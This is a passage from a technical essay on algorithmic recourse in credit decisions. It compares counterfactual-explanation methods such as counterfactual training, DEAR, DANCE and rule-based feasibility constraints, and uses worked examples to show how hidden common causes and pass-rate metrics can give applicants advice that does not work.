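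In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the data look the same whichever feature causes the other. If repayment also depends on the two features in the same way in both cases, counterfactual training would produce the same classifier and the same advice.

With a linear classifier, the method may not even learn that two features vary together. The second term changes each weight by the average difference between real members and counterfactuals, so it stops changing the weights once the averages match, even if the correlations still differ. A neural network can learn more of the pattern, but it still can't learn which feature is the cause.

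Training also changes how much an ignored downstream effect matters. In the cash-loan example, where spending has a weight of −1, each unit of extra income adds only 0.4 to the score instead of the expected 1. If retraining changed the weight on spending to −0.5, each unit would add 0.7, and if it changed the weight to −1.5, each unit would add only 0.1. No term in the training objective favours the first change over the second, because none includes the effect of income on spending.

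An applicant who acts on the advice may still have some margin if another feature changes unexpectedly, because ECCCo tends to end further inside the accepted region than a search for the nearest profile. Counterfactually trained models also withstand small disturbances better. When Altmeyer and colleagues altered test examples by up to 0.1 per feature in the direction most likely to cause an error, the accuracy of some ordinarily trained models fell almost to zero, while that of the counterfactually trained models held up well. However, these tests altered the records of existing people, not the profiles of people who had followed advice, and the downstream effects of following advice can be much larger than 0.1.

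The experiments include no interventions, so validity is always measured on the promised profile. Measuring how often the advice works would require testing it on data with known causal equations, such as the simulated loans of Budde and colleagues.

### Proxies and unequal burdens

A model that no longer uses age directly can still use it through a proxy, another feature that carries much of the same information. Suppose the earlier example also includes length of credit history, at 0.3 for the counterfactual and 0.8 for the real person. Masking age leaves a push of 0.5 on the weight for credit history, the largest of the three. Marking credit history as able only to rise would not help, because the real person's value is higher. The retrained model might not use age directly but still require a credit history that young applicants can get only by growing older.

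Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that even if a designer protects every immutable feature, some features that can change in theory may retain enough information about the protected ones to undermine the protection. Removing such proxies can also remove useful information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes "redundant encodings", in which other data reveal membership of a protected group, and cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who note that the same data are often relevant to the decision. For example, a long credit history is a sign of age, but it may also be good evidence that someone repays loans.

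Correlations can identify possible proxies, but they can't show which ones an applicant can change. For example, savings and credit history may both correlate with age, but an applicant can add to her savings this year, while her credit history grows only with time.

Making a model rely more on changeable features can also shift the burden between groups. In the census data, education and type of employment may be harder to change for underprivileged people. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a model owner could misuse the method to base decisions on features that some groups find especially hard to change, though they note that other methods carry the same risk. The cost measure would miss this because it treats the same change in a feature as equally hard for everyone. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* argues that a causal approach measures such inequalities more accurately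 when features affect one another. It also considers ways to make recourse fairer without changing the classifier.

### Plausibility and cost

For a fixed classifier, requiring plausibility can't lower the minimum cost of an accepted profile, but it doesn't always raise it, as LiCE's results on the German credit data show. Altmeyer and colleagues make the stronger claim that more plausible counterfactuals are "inevitably more costly".

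Counterfactual training avoids this limit by changing which profiles the model accepts. On the circles and the credit card data, plausibility improved and the required changes became smaller when no features were protected. These gains are relative to ECCCo's advice for an ordinarily trained model, which is seldom the smallest change available. Altmeyer and colleagues believe that this advice often ended far from the person's starting point without coming close to real members of the target class. On MNIST, greater plausibility required larger changes, as is usual, partly because tiny, meaningless changes to an image were enough to fool the ordinary classifier.

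Advice that is easy to follow can also harm other people. In his thesis, Altmeyer reports simulations in which many people followed recommendations and the lender then retrained its model on their new profiles. Advice that minimised each person's own effort shifted both the data and the model, and generally made the model less accurate. A bank could then expect more defaults and might stop offering recourse, which would hurt later applicants. Methods that aimed for plausible profiles tended to cause less damage. The simplest remedy was to continue each search until the model assigned a high probability to acceptance, which requires more effort from the applicant.

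In these simulations, everyone who received valid advice followed it and ended up with exactly the promised profile. When the lender retrained the model, it treated them all as creditworthy. The simulations therefore show how advice that requires only small changes could affect a lender and its later applicants, but they leave out downstream effects, which would give many people a different profile than promised.

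## Learning how features move together: the DEAR method

Counterfactual training changes which profiles a lender accepts, but it does not predict what else changes when an applicant acts. In *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022) proposed learning these other changes from data. Their method, DEAR (short for "disentangling algorithmic recourse"), drops the assumption that features are independent, which the new-job example showed to be unsafe, but it doesn't require the designer to supply a causal graph or equations.

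### Acting on one feature

The designer first picks a set S of features for the applicant to act on, usually just one. An encoder network then splits her profile into two parts. The first, x_S, contains her present values of those features. The second is a latent code v, which should hold whatever x_S leaves out. A decoder g rebuilds the whole profile from both parts. To predict the result of an action, the method changes x_S by an amount d, leaves v as it was, and decodes:

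x′ = g(v, x_S + d)

The search adjusts d in small steps to reduce

ℓ(f(x′), s) + λ · ‖x − x′‖₁

where f is the lender's model, s is the target score and ℓ penalises a score that misses it. It stops when the model accepts x′. REVISE also searches through a decoder, but it adjusts the code itself, so its result doesn't separate the changes an applicant should make from those that would follow. In DEAR, d is the instruction, and the decoder supplies the rest.

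If the decoder has learned that savings equal 0.3 × salary + v, the salary applicant's code v is $2,500, the same as her noise term in the causal model. The method would then predict the same savings after a pay rise as the causal model does. It follows the steps of abduction, action and prediction, with a learned decoder in place of the causal equation.

The size of the recommended change also follows the earlier rule for linear scores. For a single feature, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the approximation

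d ≈ m · r / (λ + r²)

where m is the applicant's shortfall and r is the rise in her score for each unit of the feature, including the movement of all the other features. With two features and a linear model, r is w₁ + b·w₂, except that b is now whatever slope the decoder has learned. As λ shrinks, d approaches m/r, the rise that the causal calculation gives when b is right.

### Direct and indirect cost

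If the other features move too, the distance between the old and new profiles has two parts. For one feature and a code that is independent of it, the squared distance is approximately

d² + Σⱼ (∂gⱼ/∂x_S)² · d²

The first term is the direct cost, the only cost counted by methods that assume independent features. The second is the indirect cost, which is summed over the other features j and is zero if none of them move. The derivative ∂gⱼ/∂x_S, which Pawelczyk and colleagues call an elasticity, is how much the decoder moves feature j per unit of the action. For example, if an applicant raises a feature by 2 and only one other feature moves, with an elasticity of 0.5, the direct cost is 4 and the indirect cost is 1.

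If the code v still contains information about x_S, each derivative gains an extra term, (∂gⱼ/∂v) · (∂v/∂x_S). This term, called the entanglement cost, reflects a link between features that runs through the code, and it can inflate the estimated cost of an action. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore require v to be independent of x_S.

DEAR's search penalises the distance to the whole new profile. Its indirect cost therefore includes the savings that follow the salary applicant's pay rise, which the causal search of Karimi and colleagues doesn't penalise. As a result, DEAR can pass over an action with helpful side effects in favour of one that changes less.

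### Tests on three datasets

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested DEAR on the census data, Give Me Some Credit, and COMPAS, a dataset about defendants in Broward County, Florida, used here to predict reoffending. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset. They compared DEAR with REVISE, C-CHVAE, two versions of FACE, and CLUE, which searches a generative model for profiles that the classifier labels with high certainty. These were leading methods in 2022, before the work on probabilistic circuits.

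DEAR's median cost was up to 49% lower than that of methods that search a latent code. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute this to DEAR searching over the original features, where it can use the feature that most affects the decision. FACE usually had the highest costs because its paths have to run through real cases.

The table gives the share of searches that ended in a profile the model accepted. On Give Me Some Credit, every method reached at least 99%.

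| Method | Census, logistic regression | Census, neural network | COMPAS, logistic regression | COMPAS, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 35% | 100% | 63% | 99% |
| C-CHVAE | 54% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CLUE | 38% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| FACE, nearest neighbours | 99% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| FACE, fixed radius | 74% | 99% | 99% | 39% |
| DEAR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A latent search can fail when the region of realistic profiles ends before the search reaches the decision boundary. DEAR almost never suggested a change of sex or race, while FACE did so in 29% to 41% of cases on the census and COMPAS data.

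None of these experiments checks the advice against a known causal model. All three datasets are real, so nobody knows their causal equations. The success rate measures validity on the profile that the decoder outputs, so it stays at 100% even if the decoder moves the other features too far. The main comparison also leaves out causal methods and methods that treat features as independent, so it can't show whether learning the dependence improved the advice.

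One published example suggests that the decoder's predictions can differ greatly from an action's actual effects. The model predicted that a 45-year-old woman in the census data would not earn over $50,000. DEAR directly changed only her capital loss, lowering it from 60 to 41. The decoder then raised her weekly working hours from 0 to 24 and her capital gain from 0 to 307, and gave her a specialised occupation. Smaller investment losses may well go together with skilled work in the data, but reducing them would be very unlikely to get her a job. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that DEAR's output "should not be mistaken for causal recourses", and leave open the conditions under which it would have a causal meaning.

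### When the learned movement is the causal effect

In the linear case, if the code is independent of x₁, the feature the applicant acts on, the decoder changes x₂ by the regression slope, Cov(x₁, x₂)/Var(x₁), for each unit change in x₁. This slope equals the causal effect if x₁ comes before x₂ in the causal order and no hidden common cause links the two. If x₂ causes x₁ instead, the true effect is zero. The slope can still equal the causal effect when x₁ affects x₂ through other features. For example, if salary affects savings partly by reducing debt, both the slope and the effect of a pay rise include that route.

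DEAR's training procedure may not produce the regression slope. It minimises a reconstruction error and a "Hessian penalty", which encourages the decoder to move each feature by an amount that does not depend on v. Neither term requires v to be independent of x_S. For example, a linear decoder could compute savings as c × salary + v, with an encoder that sets v to savings − c × salary. For every value of c, the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is zero, because a dollar of salary always adds c dollars of savings. At c = 0, changing salary leaves savings unchanged, which is the independent-features assumption. Only the requirement that v be independent of salary fixes c at the regression slope of 0.3.

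A shorter code would not remove this ambiguity in a linear network, because one can always add a multiple of salary to the code and subtract its effect in the decoder. Pawelczyk and colleagues report entanglement costs close to zero on all three datasets, but they measured the quantity in the penalty, which would have been zero in the linear example for any c.

For non-linear relations, *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) gives conditions under which a learned mechanism predicts correctly for an individual. The causal graph must be known, and the noise term must be independent of the feature's causes, which again excludes a hidden common cause. The feature must also either always rise or always fall as its noise term increases.

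Plečko and colleagues give an example that shows why the direction matters. A feature X is 0 or 1, and a second feature W depends on X and on normally distributed noise U with mean zero. In one model, W = X + U. In the other, the noise changes sign when X is 1, so W = U when X = 0 and W = 1 − U when X = 1. The models produce the same data, and even an experiment that set X at random could not distinguish them. But they give different results for someone with X = 0 and W = 0.5 who needs W to be at least 1 to be accepted. If she changes X to 1, her W rises to 1.5 in the first model and she is accepted, but it stays at 0.5 in the second and she is refused.

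DEAR's Hessian penalty favours the first model, in which X has the same effect on everyone. That assumption may be reasonable, but the data can't confirm it. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues add that it is unclear how to extend the direction condition to several features at once, and DEAR's decoder works on several at once.

### A hidden common cause

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that

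x₁ = z + e₁ and x₂ = 0.2·x₁ + 0.6·z + e₂

where z is hidden, and z, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed. Both z and e₁ have a variance of 1. One could think of x₁ as salary, x₂ as savings and z as the wealth of a person's parents, which helps with both.

The variance of x₁ is 2, and its covariance with x₂ is 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, so the regression slope is 0.5. The true effect is 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is called omitted-variable bias, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the general formula for it. The bias equals the slope from regressing the missing variable on x₁, here 0.5, times the missing variable's weight, here 0.6.

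For an applicant who needs to raise x₂ by 1, DEAR would recommend raising x₁ by 2. This would raise x₂ by only 0.4. She would need to raise x₁ by 5.

Checking whether the code is independent of x₁ would not reveal the mistake. The code is x₂ − 0.5·x₁, which equals 0.3·z − 0.3·e₁ + e₂. It is uncorrelated with x₁ and, because all the variables are normally distributed, also independent of it. DEAR's condition therefore holds exactly, even though the slope is wrong. The term that stays the same when she acts is 0.6·z + e₂, which is correlated with x₁.

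The independent-features assumption predicts that x₂ will not move, so its error is the size of the true effect. DEAR's error is the size of the bias. The table covers different values of the true effect and the weight of z.

| True effect of x₁ on x₂ | Weight of z | Slope DEAR uses | DEAR's error | Error if features are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
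| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

When the slope is positive, DEAR is more accurate than a method that ignores the dependence if the true effect is more than half the slope. In the original example, the true effect is less than half the slope, so ignoring the dependence gives a smaller error. A designer can estimate the slope from the data but not how much of it is causal, and so can't use the data to decide which method to prefer.

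The smaller error doesn't always lead to the better advice either. Suppose an applicant is 3 points short and, as before, the true effect is 0.2 and the slope is 0.5. One lender adds x₁ and x₂, and another subtracts x₂ from x₁.

| Lender's score | Rise in x₁ she needs | DEAR's advice | Result | Advice if features are treated as independent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2.5 | 2 | Refused | 3 | Accepted |
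| x₁ − x₂ | 3.75 | 6 | Accepted | 3 | Refused |

With the first lender, DEAR assumes x₂ will change in her favor, but most of that change doesn't happen. With the second, it overestimates a change in x₂ that hurts her, so its advice is excessive but safe. A cautious designer could calculate the figure from each method and recommend the larger. That works if the true effect lies between zero and the slope, which is a weaker assumption than either method makes alone. This assumption fails in the last row of the earlier table, where the common cause pushes the two features in opposite directions and the slope has the wrong sign.

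How DEAR selects the feature to act on makes the problem worse. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend choosing one with a large r, so that a small action changes the score a lot. But r is inflated for a feature whose slope overstates a helpful effect, so the rule tends to pick features for which the recommended action is too small.

Late payments are a likely real example. In their case study of Give Me Some Credit, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a lower count of payments 60 to 89 days late often came with a lower count in one of the other two late-payment categories. Money trouble probably raises all three. If so, an applicant who avoids one kind of late payment without solving her money trouble may see little change in the others.

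### Measuring the common cause

Adding z to the recorded features doesn't solve the problem by itself. DEAR moves every feature outside S, so it would also move z, by 0.5 for each unit of x₁. In the savings example, it would predict that the applicant's parents become richer when she gets a pay rise.

The designer could instead put z into S along with x₁ and hold it at its present value. The decoder would then capture how x₂ varies with x₁ among people with the same z, where the slope is 0.2, the true effect. But she has to know that z is a common cause, because if z were an intermediate step through which x₁ affects x₂, holding it fixed would remove part of the effect she wants to predict. She can't tell which role z has just from its correlation with the other two features.

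If z can't be measured, an instrument may help, meaning a recorded variable that is unrelated to z and affects x₂ only through x₁. Whether a variable meets these conditions is again a causal question. A pay rise that a court ordered for some employers and not for others might qualify. If it raised x₁ by 1 on average and x₂ by 0.2, the effect of x₁ on x₂ would be 0.2, regardless of how z affects them. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a non-linear version for causes that take a limited number of values, provided that the instrument takes at least as many values and strongly affects the cause.

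### Successors

Later methods also learn dependence from data, and most don't claim to predict an action's effects. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses plausibility "as a proxy" to avoid recovering the causal graph. One version takes feature values from similar people in the training data, and another samples profiles from a conditional autoencoder. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) uses a directed graph, but it defines causality as dependence among features and explicitly excludes interventions.

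In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025) go further and learn the direction of the arrows. Their method, DANCE, can use the DirectLiNGAM algorithm, which regresses features on one another and looks for a feature that is independent of the residuals. The algorithm places that feature first in the causal order and repeats the step for the rest. This works only if the relations are linear and free of cycles, and the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed. With normal noise, the two directions can fit equally well, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8. Requiring independent noise means assuming that there are no hidden common causes.

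Bobek and colleagues ran DANCE on 140 datasets and doubted that these assumptions held on all of them, so they treat the learned graph as a model of plausibility, not of causes. Including the graph improved plausibility by about 20%, but they measured plausibility by agreement with the same graph. In their wine example, a learned arrow links more residual sugar to less alcohol, and DANCE treats a profile that breaks this pattern as implausible. Both values depend on how much sugar fermentation has turned into alcohol, and a winemaker who sweetens a finished wine does not remove its alcohol.

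DANCE also differs from DEAR in how it treats individuals. Its linear version compares each feature with the value predicted from that feature's causes, and has no term for how a particular person differs from that prediction. The salary applicant has $2,500 more in savings than the line predicts. DEAR would carry this amount over to her new profile, while DANCE would penalize it as implausible.

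*RealAC* (Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2025) trains an autoencoder, without a causal graph, to produce counterfactuals in which each pair of features has the same mutual information as in the original data. Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another. It is symmetric, and it doesn't distinguish features that rise together from features that move in opposite directions. It also describes a group of profiles, so matching it does not determine how one person's savings respond to her pay.

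Arefeen and colleagues evaluated the method partly on synthetic data with known equations, which would have allowed them to simulate actions. Instead, their "causal edge score" and "dependency preservation score" compare the counterfactuals with regressions fitted to the original data. In one of the synthetic datasets, a hidden variable U sets two features, X₆ = U and X₇ = 100 − U, so their sum is always 100. Arefeen and colleagues treat this sum as a constraint that counterfactuals should respect, and list as a limitation that matching mutual information doesn't guarantee it. But under their equations, if someone raises X₆ by 10, X₇ doesn't change and the sum becomes 110. A regression would wrongly predict that X₇ falls by 10, while assuming that the features are independent would give the correct result.

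## Hand-written rules linking features

Data alone may not reveal which of two features causes the other, but people often know. A master's degree takes time, for example, so anyone who earns one will be older afterwards. A designer who cannot specify a whole causal model can still write parts of one as rules and reject advice that breaks them.

Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, argue that the usual substitutes for a causal model miss such fragments. They give the example of advising someone to get a master's degree with no change in age. A list of permitted changes allows this if education can rise, and a plausibility requirement allows it because other people of the same age may have the degree. They call a counterfactual globally feasible if the classifier accepts it, its values lie in the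 permitted ranges, and the change from the old profile satisfies every constraint that the causal model implies. A locally feasible counterfactual must also suit the particular person, who may have family reasons for not moving to another city, for example.

### Turning rules into penalties

Like REVISE, Mahajan and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, but without running a new search for each person. The encoder takes the person's features and the desired decision, and the decoder outputs a counterfactual. Training penalises counterfactuals that are far from the original profile or do not reach the desired decision by at least a set margin. A third term keeps the latent codes close to a chosen normal distribution.

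Rules add further penalties. For a feature j that can only rise, the penalty is

max(0, xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

which is zero unless the feature falls. For a pair in which x₁ raises x₂, they fit a line x₂ = α + β·x₁ to the training data, with an extra term that discourages a negative β, and penalise counterfactuals that lie far from the line. The designer supplies the direction and the sign, but the slope comes from the data. A hidden common cause can therefore distort it just as it distorts DEAR's slope.

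If the designer knows some of the causal equations, the method can use them to measure distance. Features without known causes keep the ordinary distance from their old values. For a feature v with known causes, the distance is

dist(x′ᵥ, f(new values of v's causes))

where f gives the average value of v for people with those causes. The person's old value of v does not appear, so the method, like DANCE, ignores how she differs from the average.

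In the salary example, suppose the penalty is strong enough to force every counterfactual onto the line savings = 0.3 × salary. The lowest accepted salary on that line is $90,000, with savings of $27,000. The applicant, whose savings are $2,500 above the line, would aim for a $15,000 raise when $10,000 is enough. Someone with the same salary but savings $2,500 below the line would get the same target. After the raise, he would have $24,500 in savings and a total of $212,500, and the lender would refuse him.

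Mahajan and colleagues show that their distance is equivalent to comparing the change in v with the change its causes predict, but only on average across people. Making that comparison for each person would preserve the applicant's extra $2,500 and avoid both errors.

They also depart from the standard definition of an intervention by keeping a feature tied to its causes even when someone acts on it, because they think people can rarely change a feature independently of its causes. House rent, for instance, cannot exceed income. But borrowing $5,000 from relatives breaks the link between salary and savings, so the method penalises an action that would get the applicant the loan. The designer can allow it by treating savings as a feature without causes, but then the method no longer predicts the extra savings from a pay rise.

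### Learning rules from people's judgements

Some rules are hard to write as formulas, so Mahajan and colleagues also propose learning them from examples. The trained generator produces counterfactuals, and a person labels each one feasible (o = 1) or infeasible (o = 0). Further training then adds the penalty

(o − exp(−‖x′ − q‖²))²

where q is the labelled counterfactual and x′ is the generator's new output for the same person. The exponential is 1 when the two profiles are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart, so training moves the output towards approved examples and away from rejected ones.

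These labels can capture personal limits that a single rule for everyone would miss. But a "yes" means only that the labeller thinks someone could get from the old profile to the new one. To judge whether a particular action would produce the new income, she would have to know how much the action would change income.

### The 2019 experiments

Mahajan and colleagues tested their methods on three datasets:

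- In an artificial dataset of 10,000 cases, two features raise a third. The rule requires the third to move in the same direction as the first two.
- A known causal network for Sangiovese grapes supplied another 10,000 cases. The rule requires the number of bunches to rise and fall with the number of sprouts.
- For the census data, one rule forbids a fall in age. Another requires greater age whenever education rises, and also forbids a fall in education.

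A harder version of the census task included only low earners over 35 and high earners under 45, which left 15,691 people. High earners in this sample are generally younger, so a method that follows the data tends to suggest lowering a person's age.

The baseline was CEM, which uses an autoencoder to keep its counterfactuals close to the data. All methods almost always reached the desired decision. CEM's score for following the rules was zero on the artificial data and around 40% on the other two datasets, and the new methods did better on all three. The version trained on labels followed the age rule in nearly 80% of cases after 100 labelled examples. On the artificial and grape data, the score is the harmonic mean of two pass rates, one for increases and one for decreases. It is zero if either rate is zero, so some CEM profiles may still have followed the rule on the artificial data.

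The census result is weaker evidence about linked features than it appears. Because education is categorical, the researchers trained the second rule as two separate penalties, one for lowering age and one for lowering education. Gaining a master's degree without getting older breaks the rule but incurs neither penalty.

A published example also shows how little the rule covers. The original profile describes a 41-year-old single man with some college education, a blue-collar job and "Other" recorded as his race. One counterfactual satisfies the rule by making him 46 and giving him a master's degree, but it also makes him white, married and a white-collar worker.

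The true equations were known for the artificial and grape data, so the researchers could also measure how well each counterfactual value fitted its causes. On the grape data, the methods scored similarly on this measure, with CEM lowest. CEM did much worse on the rule, however, so how well a method follows the direction of an effect does not show how well it gets the size right.

### Reachable sets

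Rules can also show that a person has no way to be accepted. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, define a person's reachable set as

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

Here the action a includes both the changes the person chooses and those the rules force. In the German credit data, for example, a rule adds a year to age for each extra year at the same address. Limits on single features cannot make one change depend on another in this way.

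An integer programme lists the set by finding the smallest permitted change, recording the resulting profile, excluding that change and searching again until none remain. If no rule links two groups of features, the programme can search each group separately. If one group has 10 reachable combinations and the other has 20, it finds those 30 and pairs them to form 200 profiles. The designer can use the list to test any model. If the lender's model refuses every profile on it, the person has no recourse under the rules.

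Kothari and colleagues illustrate this with 150 past borrowers and two features, each of which can change only from "no" to "yes".

| Has applied before | Aged 60 or over | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | Accept |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | Accept |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | Refuse |

People in the last row can reach only their present profile, so the most accurate model leaves all 42 of them without recourse, including the 15 who repaid.

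They also prove that if a model wrongly refuses fewer repayers than a person's reachable set contains, it must accept at least one profile in that set. A returning applicant under 60 can stay in the third row or move to the fourth, and these rows contain 40 of the 90 repayers. Any model that refuses fewer than 40 repayers therefore gives her recourse. The last row alone contains 15 repayers, and the most accurate model refuses 15, so the condition guarantees nothing for someone who can reach only that row.

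Kothari and colleagues then audited three kinds of model on three credit datasets, including HELOC, which covers home-equity credit lines. The table shows the share of refused people with no recourse.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

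Rules on individual features missed many infeasible actions. On HELOC with logistic regression, the method of Ustun and colleagues found an action for 99.9% of refused people when the rules covered only fixed features, whole numbers and permitted ranges. Adding limits on the direction in which features could change lowered the figure to 85.9%, but the actions for 41.1% of refused people still broke a rule linking features.

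The certificates can be wrong if the rules omit a link between features. The HELOC audit holds an external estimate of each person's credit risk fixed, and none of its joint rules links that estimate to debt. If paying down debt improves the estimate, some of the 22% may have recourse after all, like the earlier applicant whose credit score rose when she paid off her card. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only discrete features and effects that are certain to follow from an action.

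### How methods use rules in 2026

Many recent methods generate profiles first and check the rules afterwards. When Sabu and colleagues sampled from their Tractable Recourse Distributions on the census data, the lender's model accepted 32.7% of the samples, and 56.5% of those also satisfied the causal rules. Their "Causal %" score is the share of returned profiles that satisfy these rules. Their method scores 100% because it removes profiles that break the rules, while DiCE scores 72.3% on the census data and 80.3% on the German data. The score covers one rule on the census data, that more education requires greater age, and two on the German data, which link age to years at an address and years in a job. Give Me Some Credit has no causal rules, so it has no score, although its features include income and debt.

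*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) again uses penalties during training. It applies the age rule and the education-and-age rule from 2019, and for law students, rules based on entrance-exam score and school tier. The researchers train separate versions for the single-feature rule and the two-feature rule. The table compares the share of profiles that pass under FCx with the share under the 2019 method, which they ran themselves.

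| Dataset | One feature: 2019 method | One feature: FCx | Pair: 2019 method | Pair: FCx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (Adult) | 65.4% | 74.9% | 70.4% | 82.9% |
| Law school | 88.6% | 93.3% | 75.5% | 94.6% |
| Folktables, a newer census dataset | 81.3% | 91.0% | 68.0% | 84.3% |

FCx clearly follows the rules more often. But about one in six of its census profiles still breaks the education-and-age rule, even though its abstract uses the phrase "guaranteeing feasibility".

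FCx also learns "soft" rules from a causal graph that an algorithm estimates from the data. It penalises covariance between features that the graph does not link directly, and linked pairs whose covariance falls below a threshold. These penalties can work against real causal relations. If education raises income and income raises savings, education and savings will vary together without a direct arrow, and the first penalty discourages this. If a higher salary reduces debt, their covariance is negative, and the second penalty pushes it upwards. Like RealAC's mutual information, covariance is symmetric, so both penalties discard the direction of the arrow.

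Other rules describe which profiles can exist. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) mine some of these rules from data and write others by hand, such as one that forbids anyone under 17 from having a doctorate. Their method moves each counterfactual to a nearby profile that breaks no rule, then searches again if the model no longer accepts the new profile. They distinguish this task from recourse, and they leave out causal methods because these require "unavailable structural causal models".

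### A degree that passes every rule

Suppose a lender requires an applicant's income and savings to total at least $80,000. A 30-year-old applicant with a bachelor's degree earns $45,000 and has $20,000 in savings. The lender recommends a profile with a master's degree, and she spends two years earning one. The degree adds $8,000 to her income and costs her $12,000 in savings.

| | Now | Promised profile | After she gets the degree |
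|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Education | Bachelor's | Master's | Master's |
| Income | $45,000 | $62,000 | $53,000 |
| Savings | $20,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $65,000 | $82,000 | $61,000 |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted | Refused |

The promised profile and the profile she ends up with both satisfy the rules that age cannot fall and that a higher degree requires greater age, even though the profile she ends up with is further from acceptance than the one she started with. The rules would allow any income because they don't specify how the degree affects it.

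Adding the rule that a higher degree never lowers income would not help, since both profiles satisfy it. The lender could use the rule to give more cautious advice by assuming that income won't rise. But when the rule is only a filter, it accepts the promised profile, which includes an extra $17,000 in income.

Even exact rules can leave out an effect. In the German data of Kothari and colleagues, completing a first year in a job adds a year to age, and so does another year at the same address. But no rule links the job to the address, so a profile can gain a year of age and a year of employment with no change in years at the address. An applicant who stays in her home while she works that year would also gain a year at the address.

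### What a pass rate measures

A pass rate is calculated from the old profile and the promised one. It does not use the profile that results from the action, so it would be the same whether the master's degree added $8,000 to income or nothing. Checking the rules can catch impossible advice, but passing the check shows only that the advice does not break the chosen rules.

The same counterfactual can pass one set of rules and break another. *PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) uses rules for the census data that fix age but let education move one level up or down. A move from a bachelor's to a master's degree at the same age passes these rules but breaks the 2019 rule. The counterfactual that turned a 41-year-old into a 46-year-old with a master's degree passes the 2019 rule but breaks PACE's. All of PACE's profiles pass its own rules, which Iakovets and colleagues say is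 "expected by construction", but the method found an accepted profile for only 24% of people. A random search restricted to the same rules did equally well in a smaller test.

DiCE appears in four of these studies, each of which tested it on the same census data under different rules.

| Study | Rules | DiCE profiles that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Asael and colleagues | Mined and hand-written rules about possible profiles | 0% |
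| Iakovets and colleagues | Fixed age and sex, small steps in education, occupation and hours | 4% |
| Markou and colleagues | More education requires greater age, and age cannot fall if education stays the same | 12% |
| Sabu and colleagues | More education requires greater age | 72% |

The studies also used different classifiers and settings, so the rules do not explain the whole range. None of the four percentages estimates how many people would be accepted after following DiCE's advice.

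## Recourse from a causal graph with unknown equations, or from several possible graphs

A designer without a full causal model may still know the causal graph but not its equations, or may have narrowed the graph down to a few candidates. The usual defence of using actionability and plausibility instead of a causal model overlooks this partial knowledge. It accepts that estimating how many people a lender would accept after they follow some advice takes a causal model, but holds that nobody has one. Asael and colleagues left causal methods out of their comparison for this reason.

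### No guarantee without the equations

A theorem in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* partly supports the defence. If an action has downstream effects, a designer can in general guarantee its success only if she knows the true equations. More data, even from experiments, cannot replace that knowledge. The proof uses two causal models that produce the same observations and the same experimental results. For one person, the same action leaves a feature at the bottom of its range in the first model and raises it to the top in the second. Even the true equations may not be enough, because a person's record can fit several values of her noise terms.

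Plečko and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the noise may change sign. In the first model W = X + U, and the second is the same except that U changes sign when X is 1. Suppose U has a variance of 1. The table shows what happens to three refused applicants who change X from 0 to 1 and need W to be at least 1.

| W before | W after, first model | Decision | W after, second model | Decision |
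|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Accepted | 0.5 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | Accepted | 1 | Accepted |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | Refused | 1.5 | Accepted |

In both models, W averages 0 among people with X = 0 and 1 among people with X = 1, with the same spread. Changing the sign of U doesn't affect these distributions because U is symmetric around zero. An experiment that sets X at random for the whole population compares the same two groups, so it would show that X raises W by 1 on average, but not which people gain. The share of refused applicants with X = 0 who would succeed by changing X also differs between the models, from 41% in the first to 59% in the second.

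The theorem exempts actions that have no downstream effects, such as borrowing $5,000 to increase savings in the salary example.

### Averaging over possible equations

After proving the theorem, the researchers proposed two methods that look for actions with a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. Both methods need the causal graph and assume no hidden common causes.

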